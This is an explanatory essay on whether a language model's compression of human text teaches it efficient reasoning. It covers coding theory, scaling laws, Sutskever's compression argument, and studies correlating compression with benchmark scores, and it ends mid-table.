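# Whether AI's compression of human knowledge yields more efficient reasoning, and what that would imply for AI capability growth

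## What does it mean to say that AI compresses human knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a passage. Its developers train it by adjusting the network until the pieces that people actually wrote get high probabilities. Information theorists have known since the 1940s that predicting data well and describing it briefly are the same problem, so it is fair to call this training compression. Some researchers also think that a network that has compressed a large part of human writing into a fairly small set of numbers has learned the reasoning behind the writing, in a compact form that might run on much less hardware than the largest models need. If so, AI could improve faster than the supply of chips alone would suggest. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, which people often conflate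 when they use the word "compression".

### The basic terms

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters on average in a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters, or weights. Llama 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

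Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, of which roughly half were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and the rest text in many languages. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. One form that matters a good deal for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards the correct attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for mathematics and code. Models that reason at length usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before the final answer.

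The prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that the model had enough data. A later and more widely used formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model named Chinchilla. As van Duijn and colleagues give it, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has a loss of about

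1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself. The other two terms are how much a finite network and finite data add to it. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94.

### Why prediction is a form of coding

If a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, the sender can use a method called arithmetic coding to try to transmit a passage in as few bits as possible. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. The sender then keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the passage. The message is a binary number that identifies the final interval. The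 receiver can compute the same shares and use them to recover the tokens from the number one by one.

Each binary digit halves the range of possible numbers. A token with a predicted probability of 1/8 shrinks the interval to an eighth of its width, which is three halvings, so encoding it takes 3 bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and the passage takes the sum over its tokens, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out.

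That sum is the prediction loss added up over the passage and expressed in bits. (Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 uses natural logarithms; it equals about 2.8 bits per token, so the 1/8 example is close to the typical case.) *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the standard way of training language models as a "maximum-compression objective". *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, as a result, the model with the lower loss on a text can encode it in fewer bits. Researchers can therefore compare how well models compress a text without running the coder. They usually report the result in bits per character or per byte, because different models split text into different tokens, which makes their losses per token not directly comparable.

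Delétang and colleagues did run the coder. They used Chinchilla to encode the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump, and the output was 8.3% of the original size, or about 0.66 bits per byte (0.083 × 8). The ordinary file compressor gzip managed 32.3%. Chinchilla had the advantage of training data that included Wikipedia, and the 8.3% leaves out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. With the weights included, the total came to 14,008% of the original size, so Chinchilla is impractical for sending this file even though it predicts the text very well.

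### Four things that go by the name of compression

Encoding text in few bits is lossless, meaning the receiver gets every character back. Researchers usually test it on text the model has not seen, so that a good score reflects prediction rather than memory.

Storing what a model has learned in its weights, by contrast, is lossy, and most of the detail cannot be recovered. Henry Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares it to a JPEG, which shrinks a photograph from about 25 megabytes to 3 by dropping colour variation that the eye hardly notices. A language model keeps whatever helps to predict the next token and loses much of the rest. Post-training then changes the goal, which changes what is worth keeping. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind that essay, explicitly separates this sense of compression from the use of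 a model as a lossless coder. It estimates how much information a model's internal activations carry about the text it has read and about the text to come. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2, the activations first gained information about the coming text, and later in pretraining lost information about the input that did not help with prediction. The measurement is approximate, because tracking every possible context is intractable and most of the paper's results condition on single tokens, but it gives the compression metaphor some empirical support.

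Developers can make a model smaller after training it. They can prune connections that contribute little, or store each parameter at lower precision, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35, usually with some loss of quality. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

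Shortening the chain of thought reduces the amount of text a model writes before answering, but leaves the network at its full size. It is different from compressing the model's working memory, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. The University of Edinburgh's *Shrinking AI memory boosts accuracy* describes a method of this second kind, which reduces the memory that a long chain of thought takes up without shortening the chain.

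Success at one of these kinds of compression is weak evidence of success at the others. Chinchilla's compression score on Wikipedia doesn't show how far anyone could shrink Chinchilla itself, and a quantized model's answers can be just as wordy as the original's.

"Human knowledge" is also imprecise. Conklin points out that the internet is a biased sample of what people write, and that what people write is only part of what they know and think. A model can learn reasoning that nobody wrote down only from its traces in the text, if at all.

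### How much room the weights have

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, occupy 1.12 trillion bits. If the model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that works out to about 0.075 bits of storage per token. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a figure of 0.07 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, agreed and called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training documents.

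At Llama 3's rate of 3.94 characters per token, the training text comes to about 59 terabytes. If a compressor could reduce all of it to 8.3% of its size, as Chinchilla did with Wikipedia, nearly 5 terabytes would remain, about 35 times the size of the weights. This calculation is rough, since Wikipedia is not typical of the web. It implies that the model cannot be storing most of its training text verbatim, even in compressed form.

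The 0.075 figure is an average, and a passage that recurs thousands of times in the data can take up far more than its share, which is one reason developers remove duplicates before training. The figure is also the storage available, not a measurement of the information stored. A 16-bit parameter need not hold 16 bits of information, just as a hard disk need not be full. Only experiments can establish how much a parameter does hold.

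### Three kinds of efficiency, and what a token costs

"More efficient reasoning" can also mean several things. Parameter efficiency is how capable a model is for its number of parameters. Token efficiency is how few tokens it generates to reach a correct answer. Training efficiency is how little computation and data it takes to train a model to a given level of capability.

Developers often trade one kind of efficiency for another. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla formula, such a model should reach a loss of 1.95, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla, with about a ninth of the parameters and roughly a fifth more training computation. These losses are calculated from the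 formula and don't compare the actual models, which were trained on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Meta gave up some training efficiency to get a model that needs much less computation to run.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan and colleagues derived this rule for "dense" networks, in which every parameter is used for every token, and estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts only the parameters that a token uses, and *EvoRouter* (2026) prices its models in the same way. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. It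 therefore needs about 74 billion operations to generate a token, compared with 140 billion for a dense 70-billion-parameter model. This saves arithmetic but not memory, which must still hold all 671 billion parameters, so the model may need fewer processors without needing fewer memory chips.

The rule also leaves out the computation spent attending to earlier text, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their passages were short. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, their formula implies that this computation equals the rest at around 60,000 tokens, so the rule underestimates the total for a small model with a very long chain of thought.

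For shorter answers, the number of operations a model uses is roughly two times its active parameters times the tokens it generates. An 8-billion-parameter model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem uses 160 trillion operations. A 70-billion-parameter model that solves it in 1,000 tokens uses 140 trillion. If both answers are right, the smaller model is far more parameter-efficient but saves no computation.

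### The claim in four steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument from compression to faster AI progress looks like this:

1. Training a language model compresses text.
2. What the model extracts in doing so includes general reasoning, and not only facts and turns of phrase.
3. That reasoning can be held in a small model and run cheaply.
4. Cheaper reasoning speeds up the growth of AI capability.

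Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A model could compress text very well by learning grammar, style and many common facts, yet learn little reasoning that works in unfamiliar cases. It could learn real reasoning that relies on broad knowledge throughout, so that nobody can build a smaller model that keeps the reasoning without the knowledge. Or small models that reason well could arrive, and capability growth could still depend on something else, such as how long experiments take.

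Delétang and colleagues argue that training compresses text. This claim is close to a mathematical identity and hardly anyone disputes it, but people disagree about what it implies.

The argument that compression produces general reasoning often starts from a model's limited capacity. *The Slogan Strikes Again*, a forum post, argues that a model too small to memorize its training text must learn something instead. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model learns to reason. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has gone further and argued that compression leads to understanding. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things, giving the network knowledge and making it intelligent as it absorbs the algorithmic patterns in the text.

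Karpathy also argues most clearly that a small model could reason well. He wants researchers to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core", which would still solve problems but look facts up. He proposed this as a research direction and did not claim that anyone had built one.

Someone can accept the other three steps without accepting the step to faster growth. Karpathy himself expects artificial general intelligence to blend into the 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries. His forecast is about the economy, and AI capability could grow quickly for some time before it affected economic growth. But he evidently does not think that a compact reasoner would, by itself, make the world's output grow much faster.

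## Why might compressing text teach a model to reason?

The argument that compression can teach reasoning relies on an idea much older than language models. When data follow a rule, the shortest way to describe the data is usually to state the rule, so a learner that must compress the data does best by finding the rule. The mathematics behind this is sound, but much of it concerns ideal learners with unlimited time and is hard to apply to the networks people actually train.

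### From probabilities to short programs

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that compression has a limit. For text from a fixed source, no code that a receiver can decode unambiguously averages fewer bits than the source's entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p when p is the true probability. A model with the wrong probabilities needs more bits, and arithmetic coding adds a little on top. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the average length at no more than

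entropy of the source + excess prediction loss of the model + 2 bits

The 2 bits cover the whole message, however long it is.

Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) attributes part of it to the writer's freedom to finish a passage in different ways. The paper cites a loss of 0.54 bits per byte for the largest Llama 3.1 model on a varied collection of text, and 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3. It also argues that a model generalises worse if training pushes its loss on the training text below the entropy, because the remaining gains come from memorising accidental details of that text. The paper's experiments, on models of up to 250 million parameters, are consistent with this.

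*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts. This measure dates from the 1960s and does not use probabilities. Switching to another programming language changes the length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string.

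In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor based on the same principle. It considers every possible program, keeps those whose output matches the data so far, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so a program that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. Its forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. On any data, its total loss exceeds that of any other computable predictor by at most roughly the number of bits needed to write that predictor down. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but it is the formal ideal of learning by compression.

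The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a more practical relative. It restricts the search to a chosen set of models and picks the one with the smallest value of

L(model) + L(data given model)

where L is a length in bits. The first term is the cost of writing down the model, and the second is the cost of everything the model fails to predict.

### A worked example

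Take the table of all sums a + b modulo 97, where a and b run from 0 to 96 and every result of 97 or more has 97 subtracted from it. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and each takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits. There are several ways to describe it:

| Description | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| List every entry | 62,100 |
| List half the entries, and use a + b = b + a for the rest | 31,400 |
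| List one row, and shift it by one place for each later row | 640, plus a short instruction |
| Give the rule as a 48-character line of Python | 384 |

A learner saves bits at each stage, even when it only partly understands the rule. The rule also works with noisy data. If 1% of the entries contained misprints, the program would need a list of exceptions at about 20 bits each, but the total would still be only about 2,200 bits.

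A learner that has seen fewer than about 58 entries can list them in under 384 bits, so minimum description length favours memorising them. Above that number, the rule is shorter and, unlike a list, also fills in entries the learner has not seen.

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth turned this observation into a guarantee in 1987. Even *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay that attacks the idea of intelligence as compression, accepts their theorem. A simple version has a short proof. Suppose that a rule gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it nevertheless fits m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^b rules that are b bits long, so the chance that any bad one among them fits is at most 2^b × (1 − ε)^m. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every b-bit rule that fits all the examples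 has an error rate below

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If a 384-bit program fits 4,700 random entries of the addition table, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on less than 5.8% of the table. For a 62,100-bit list, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the error rate of more than 900%, which guarantees nothing.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the test cases come from the same distribution, and that the set of possible rules is fixed in advance. Language models fit these assumptions poorly, because neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent and a new research problem is not a random draw from the internet. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a short rule exists or that a learner can find one in reasonable time.

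### How a network pays for its own size

Language model training departs from this theory because the training loss measures only L(data given model). It leaves out the size of the network, even though Chinchilla's weights, for example, were far larger than the Wikipedia file it compressed.

Storing the weights number by number is a wasteful way to describe a model, though, so Finzi and colleagues use a more compact method called prequential coding. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's predictions, both sides train on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the slightly better network. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model, without any weights being sent. The total length of the encoded text is the area under the training loss curve. The part of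 that area above the final loss estimates how much information went into the weights.

For the Chinchilla formula with 1.4 trillion training tokens, this estimate is about 130 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which is about a ninth of the space the weights take up. The method is a heuristic, and Finzi and colleagues found that it typically gives results several times higher than a more rigorous method. Still, it suggests that a network trained on fresh text minimises something close to the full description length, because a general rule learned early saves bits on all the text that follows.

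### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever combined these ideas in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported on the talk, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* gives a machine-generated transcript. He began by noting that bounds like the one above explain why a network trained on labelled examples does well on similar examples. He knew of no comparable guarantee for pretraining, where developers optimise one objective but care about others.

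Sutskever answered with a thought experiment about two collections of data, X and Y, and a very good compressor. The compressor should do at least as well on both together as on each separately, because it can use patterns in X to shorten Y. The number of bits this saves measures how much structure X and Y share. Suppose X is an addition table and Y is the matching subtraction table. Each needs 384 bits on its own, but a program that produces the addition table can be extended to cover subtraction with only about 90 more bits. In Sutskever's version, X is the pretraining data and Y is the task somebody cares about.

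A compressor that finds all the structure X and Y share has what he called low regret, meaning that no other method could have got more help from X. He acknowledged that even a perfect compressor gains nothing from X if X contains nothing useful for Y.

The perfect compressor would be Kolmogorov's, which replaces data with the shortest program that outputs it. No other compressor could do much better, because a program can include and run any other compressor. Sutskever extended this idea to real systems by describing a neural network as a small computer and gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights during training, as a search over the programs it can run. He called the result a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor". This part is an analogy, and no theorem shows that gradient descent finds anything close to the shortest program.

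His best-known illustration of why good enough prediction requires reasoning is a detective novel. When the text is about to name the murderer, a model that predicts the name well must have worked out the answer from the evidence.

The example also shows how weak the pressure to reason can be. With ten equally likely suspects, the murderer's name takes 3.3 bits to encode. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 280,000 bits at Chinchilla's average of 2.8 bits per token. Solving the crime saves about 0.001% of that total, and a model can save far more by learning idiom and genre conventions. Similar small savings recur in proofs, programs and arguments across the training data, so there is some pressure to reason. But a model could achieve most of the available compression before it had learned much of the reasoning.

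Prediction can teach a model methods of inference that the source of its data never used, at least in a simple setting. This matters because the novelist chose a murderer and wrote the clues to fit, without ever solving the crime, so a model that only imitated that process might not learn to do detective work. Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of this problem by generating sequences of symbols from a random table of transition probabilities and showing a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) only part of the table. The transformer learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data did no such estimating.

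In 2023, Delétang and colleagues reported that Chinchilla, a text model, compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC, formats designed for those purposes. This was an early sign that a text model's abilities extend beyond text, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may appear. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a network that is good at continuing recent patterns can exploit that without knowing what a picture shows.

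### Short descriptions that are out of reach

A short description helps a learner only if they can find it and run it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. If a text lists the primes first, a reader with realistic computing power can predict the product, but if it lists the product first, the primes look random to that reader. Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same for both orders because it ignores running time.

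Cryptography depends on such gaps. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The key and the generator together briefly describe the sequence, but Finzi and colleagues prove that an efficient learner can't benefit from this description and needs nearly as many bits to encode the sequence as to encode true noise.

They therefore measure information relative to a computing budget. Among the programs that run within the budget, they choose the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that a learner with that budget can extract. The remaining bits are noise to that learner, even if a more powerful one could predict them.

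Their experiments with cellular automata show both sides of this. A cellular automaton here is a row of on-off cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. For one chaotic rule, they hid some of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the row four steps later. The model learned to infer the hidden cells, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of cells hidden.

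With another rule, one model predicted a distant state directly, while a second wrote out the intermediate states. The direct model gradually improved as its training budget grew, apparently by learning more shortcuts about how patterns move and collide. The step-by-step model did worse at first, but beyond a certain budget it suddenly overtook the direct model. Its description length also dropped sharply, probably because it had found the simple underlying rule.

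The short program was slower than the large set of shortcuts because it had to apply the rule step by step, much as a model writes out a chain of thought, while the shortcuts gave an answer at once. If language models behave the same way, the extra tokens a small reasoner generates could offset some or all of the savings from having fewer parameters.

Better compression also doesn't always mean that a model has learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, so those models compressed their data less well. But they matched the others on chess puzzles and clearly beat them at judging which side was ahead. Recovering the moves from the final position seems to have forced them to learn more about the board.

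### When a compressor is also a predictor

Sutskever said that every compressor can be turned into a predictor and vice versa. Mazor and colleagues show in their October 2026 paper that this is true only under a certain condition.

Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor, and the case for language models depends on this conversion. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor if it is monotone, which means that texts in alphabetical order get codes in the same order. All texts with the same opening then occupy one unbroken range of codes, and a predictor can find the ends of that range by binary search. To get the probability of "sat" after "the cat", it divides the share of codes for texts that begin "the cat sat" by the share for texts that begin "the cat". The resulting predictor is at least as close to optimal as the compressor.

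Without monotonicity, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, a text might open with a long pseudorandom sequence and end with the key that generated it. A compressor that reads the whole text first can store just the key, but a predictor working from left to right reaches the sequence before the key, so its predictions save almost no space on the sequence. Mazor and colleagues prove that for some sources an efficient compressor reaches the entropy exactly, while every efficient predictor misses it by an amount proportional to the text's length.

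They also explain why ordinary compressors made poor text generators. Delétang and colleagues had turned compressors into predictors by measuring how much each possible next token lengthened the compressed file. File lengths come in whole bits, so this method can't represent a 60–40 chance accurately. If it treats the two outcomes as equally likely, it loses about 0.03 bits per token, or 30 bits over 1,000 tokens. The new construction works with complete texts, so these losses don't add up.

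The theorem strengthens the first step of the wider argument, but it is a result about probabilities and code lengths and has no bearing on whether a good predictor reasons.

### Short codes that explain nothing

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask what separates a compression that brings insight from one that only saves space. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws, which predict where Venus will be next month. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand. Shorthand exploits real patterns too, but they are patterns in the notation, so it doesn't help predict where Venus will be.

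Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding makes compression possible but is not the same as compression. They think the right question about a language model is which structure it has captured and how deep that structure goes. The training loss can't be used to determine this, because a bit saved through knowledge of physics lowers it as much as a bit saved through knowledge of spelling.

Extreme brevity can also make reasoning harder. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Jean Nicod, who in 1917 reduced a system of logic to one axiom with a single connective, ↑, meaning "not both". This shortened the rules but made almost every use of them longer. "A or B", for instance, becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

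*Compression Presupposes Its Object* raises a different objection, that every theorem about short codes depends on a choice of model class or programming language that no theorem makes. The 384-bit addition rule, for instance, assumes Python. On a machine without built-in arithmetic, the program would be longer, and memorising would remain the better option for more of the data. Such differences may determine what a finite network learns, even though theorists can treat them as constants. The essay also points out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a separate planner that searches for good actions. If reasoning includes that kind of search, prediction alone may not provide it.

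LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, automatically rejected it because the author had used AI to polish the prose, so these points have to be judged on their merits. I think they are valid as limits on the theory. The essay's main conclusion, that intelligence is not compression, is less relevant here, because compression could teach a model to reason even if intelligence is something different.

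### What is still conjecture

Shannon's bound, the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor and the Occam theorem are proven, and the limits on efficient learners are proven under the usual assumptions of cryptography. None of these results is about transformers trained by gradient descent on human writing. To apply them to these models, one has to conjecture that general methods of reasoning are among the shortest practical descriptions of text, that training finds those methods, and that the methods still work on problems unlike the training data.

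The evidence that compressing text teaches reasoning is suggestive. Finzi and colleagues estimate that text contains more learnable structure than chess games or images, and over 99% of the information in their image data was noise to the models they used. Their estimate fits the observation that pretraining on text helps with a wide range of other tasks. But their measure, epiplexity, shows how much structure the data contains, not whether any of it is reasoning, and they stress that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular task.

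According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at Sutskever's talk pointed out another weakness. The order of the data makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity, but it does affect what a network learns, as in the chess experiment.

Sutskever himself later told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. An ideal compressor would learn a rule from very few examples, and by that standard the models he described are far from ideal.

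## Do models that compress text better also reason better?

The theory doesn't settle whether compressing human text teaches a network to reason, but researchers can compare the two abilities across many models. Among models that have only been pretrained, the better compressors are also much better at mathematics and code. However, this relationship depends heavily on which text the models compress, and it appears not to hold after post-training.

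### The first broad comparison

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and three colleagues compared 31 public base models from many developers. Base models have gone through pretraining but not post-training. The team tested the models on a selection from 12 benchmarks and measured how many bits per character each one needed to encode fresh text.

The researchers matched the text to the ability being tested: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python files from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They used the most recent text they could get, from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. They gave every model the same context length, 1,900 tokens, because a longer context makes prediction easier.

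Across all three areas, the correlation between a model's average score and its bits per character was −0.93. (A correlation of −1 would put every model on a straight line, with scores rising as bits fall.) Scores typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points, little more than the effect of rewording the questions. The first column of correlations below comes from the paper, and the second applies the same calculation to the models with 6 to 7 billion parameters in the paper's tables.

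| Ability | Text compressed | All models | 6–7 billion parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.94 (19 models) | −0.81 (7 models) |
| Coding | Python code | −0.94 (28 models) | −0.96 (10 models) |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.95 (19 models) | −0.94 (8 models) |

In mathematics, each 0.01 bits per character saved was associated with about 2.5 more points on the benchmarks. A tiny saving in bits can accompany a large gain in problem solving, as with predicting the murderer's name in Sutskever's detective novel.

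The mathematics result leaves out three models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Huang and colleagues found that these models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions, which suggested that some of the questions were in their training data. The exclusion seems reasonable, but it makes the correlation look stronger. With the Qwen models included, it weakens to about −0.89.

### Could size or training data explain it?

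Larger models compress text better and also score better, so size could produce the correlation even if compression contributed nothing to reasoning. As a simple test, the last column of the table gives the correlation among models of the same size. It would mostly disappear if size were the whole explanation, but it hardly changes in coding and mathematics. The same-size correlation is weaker for knowledge, where Mistral-7B alone accounts for much of it.

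Training data are a more plausible common cause. DeepSeek's general 7-billion-parameter model needed 0.500 bits per character on mathematics papers and averaged 22.8 on the mathematics benchmarks. Its specialised mathematics model of the same size needed 0.420 bits and averaged 49.4. Mathematical training data would help a model both predict papers and solve problems, and the correlation can't show whether better prediction contributed to better problem-solving.

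It is hard to design an experiment that would separate the two, because developers can lower a model's loss only indirectly, by changing its data, size or design. But the mathematics results show that models with equal compression can differ in how well they reason, so compression doesn't capture everything that matters. At about 0.43 bits per character, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma averaged 34.7, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged 40.4, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2. Size doesn't explain these gaps either, since DeepSeek's small mathematics model beat the 34-billion-parameter Llemma by 7 points with slightly worse compression.

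### Does it matter which text?

On individual benchmarks, the correlation was only slightly weaker for reasoning than for factual recall. It was −0.95 for TriviaQA, which tests recall, −0.92 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.90 for MATH, which uses harder competition problems.

The choice of text makes a much larger difference. Huang and colleagues reported that the correlation between mathematics scores and compression weakened significantly when they measured compression on web pages. Their tables contain both measurements for 16 general-purpose models outside the Qwen series. For these models, the correlation is −0.97 on mathematics papers and −0.79 on web pages.

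Model size probably explains part of the −0.79 correlation. Among the six models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation is still −0.96 on mathematics papers but only −0.59 on web pages, which could easily be chance with so few models. Llama 2, for example, compressed web pages better than Yi-6B (0.612 bits per character against 0.638) but scored about 7 points lower in mathematics.

This counts against the strong version of the compression argument. If compressing ordinary text produced general reasoning, models that compress web pages better should usually be better at mathematics, even among models of the same size. The data better fit a more modest claim, that models which predict mathematical writing well are usually good at mathematics.

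### A different curve for code

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Using the earlier study's method, they found no clear correlation.

The researchers suspected that the benchmarks were misjudging some models, because base models often fail coding tests by formatting an answer badly or leaving a placeholder, and some developers include instruction data in pretraining, which raises scores. The researchers therefore trained every model briefly on up to 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers, drawn from sources the models should already have seen. On one benchmark, a small model called StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers before this training and 1 after it. The researchers also widened the tests to cover several programming languages and four kinds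 of task: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and working out what it does.

With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, not the score itself. On the resulting curve, each equal saving in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If one saving raised a model's score from 10% to 20%, the next saving of the same size would raise it to 40%, whereas a straight line would give 30%. The curve must flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.

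The paper argues that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. That is plausible, because the two shapes fit the earlier coding data for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters almost equally well. The evidence for the curve is not decisive, though. The paper is a preprint still under review, and it doesn't make clear whether the errors it reports, 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, are in the same units. The shape matters for forecasts because, if the curve is right, further improvements in compression would bring larger gains than past ones did.

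Xuyang and colleagues also found that compression predicts a model's overall coding ability across the four tasks better than its ability at any one of them, including the one closest to pure reasoning. They attribute some of this difference to small test sets, particularly for code repair.

### Compression inside the network

Lossy compression inside a network correlates more weakly with benchmark performance. Conklin and colleagues compared 47 models on six benchmarks. For each model, they estimated how much information its activations carried about the upcoming text and about the text already read, then divided the first estimate by the second. A higher ratio means the model keeps less irrelevant detail.

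The ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average benchmark score. The amount of information about the coming text had almost no correlation by itself (0.08), so the better models differed mainly in discarding more information. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning, where the tests included murder mysteries of about 1,000 words. It did not predict how well models followed precise instructions, such as a word limit.

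The researchers measured the ratio on ordinary web text, so the result connects general compression with reasoning. But the correlation of 0.52 is only moderate. They also found a stronger correlation, 0.76, between performance and how well a model's activations distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. People often prefer an answer because it is correct, so this measurement may partly reflect whether the model recognises correct answers.

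The meaning of "optimal" compression is also debatable for a general-purpose model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that the theory defines it relative to a known target, while users may ask a language model about anything in the text. A detail that doesn't help predict the next words may be what a user asks about later.

Small models had trouble with this kind of compression. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 slowly moved away from the theoretical optimum late in pretraining, unlike the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a given body of data may require a minimum number of parameters to compress well. If so, a small model trained on everything may be a poor way to get a compact reasoner, although one trained on simpler data might do better.

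### Charging for computation

None of these comparisons takes account of how much computation a model uses. Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Information Capacity*, tried to correct for this with a score they calculated for 52 models on five collections of text. The score is

(bits of original text per token − bits per token after compression + a constant) / log₂(operations per token)

The constant, which is −24 for the mixed collection, makes models of different sizes in the same family score about the same. For example, Qwen3-8B's tokens average 33.80 bits of text, which the model compresses to 2.87 bits using 15.4 billion operations per token. The base-2 logarithm of 15.4 billion is about 33.8, so the model's score is (33.80 − 2.87 − 24) / 33.8, or about 0.205.

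The score is much more sensitive to how a model divides text into tokens than to how well it predicts them:

| Model | Size after compression | Text per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.7% | 34.82 bits | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 33.80 bits | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 32.84 bits | 0.178 |

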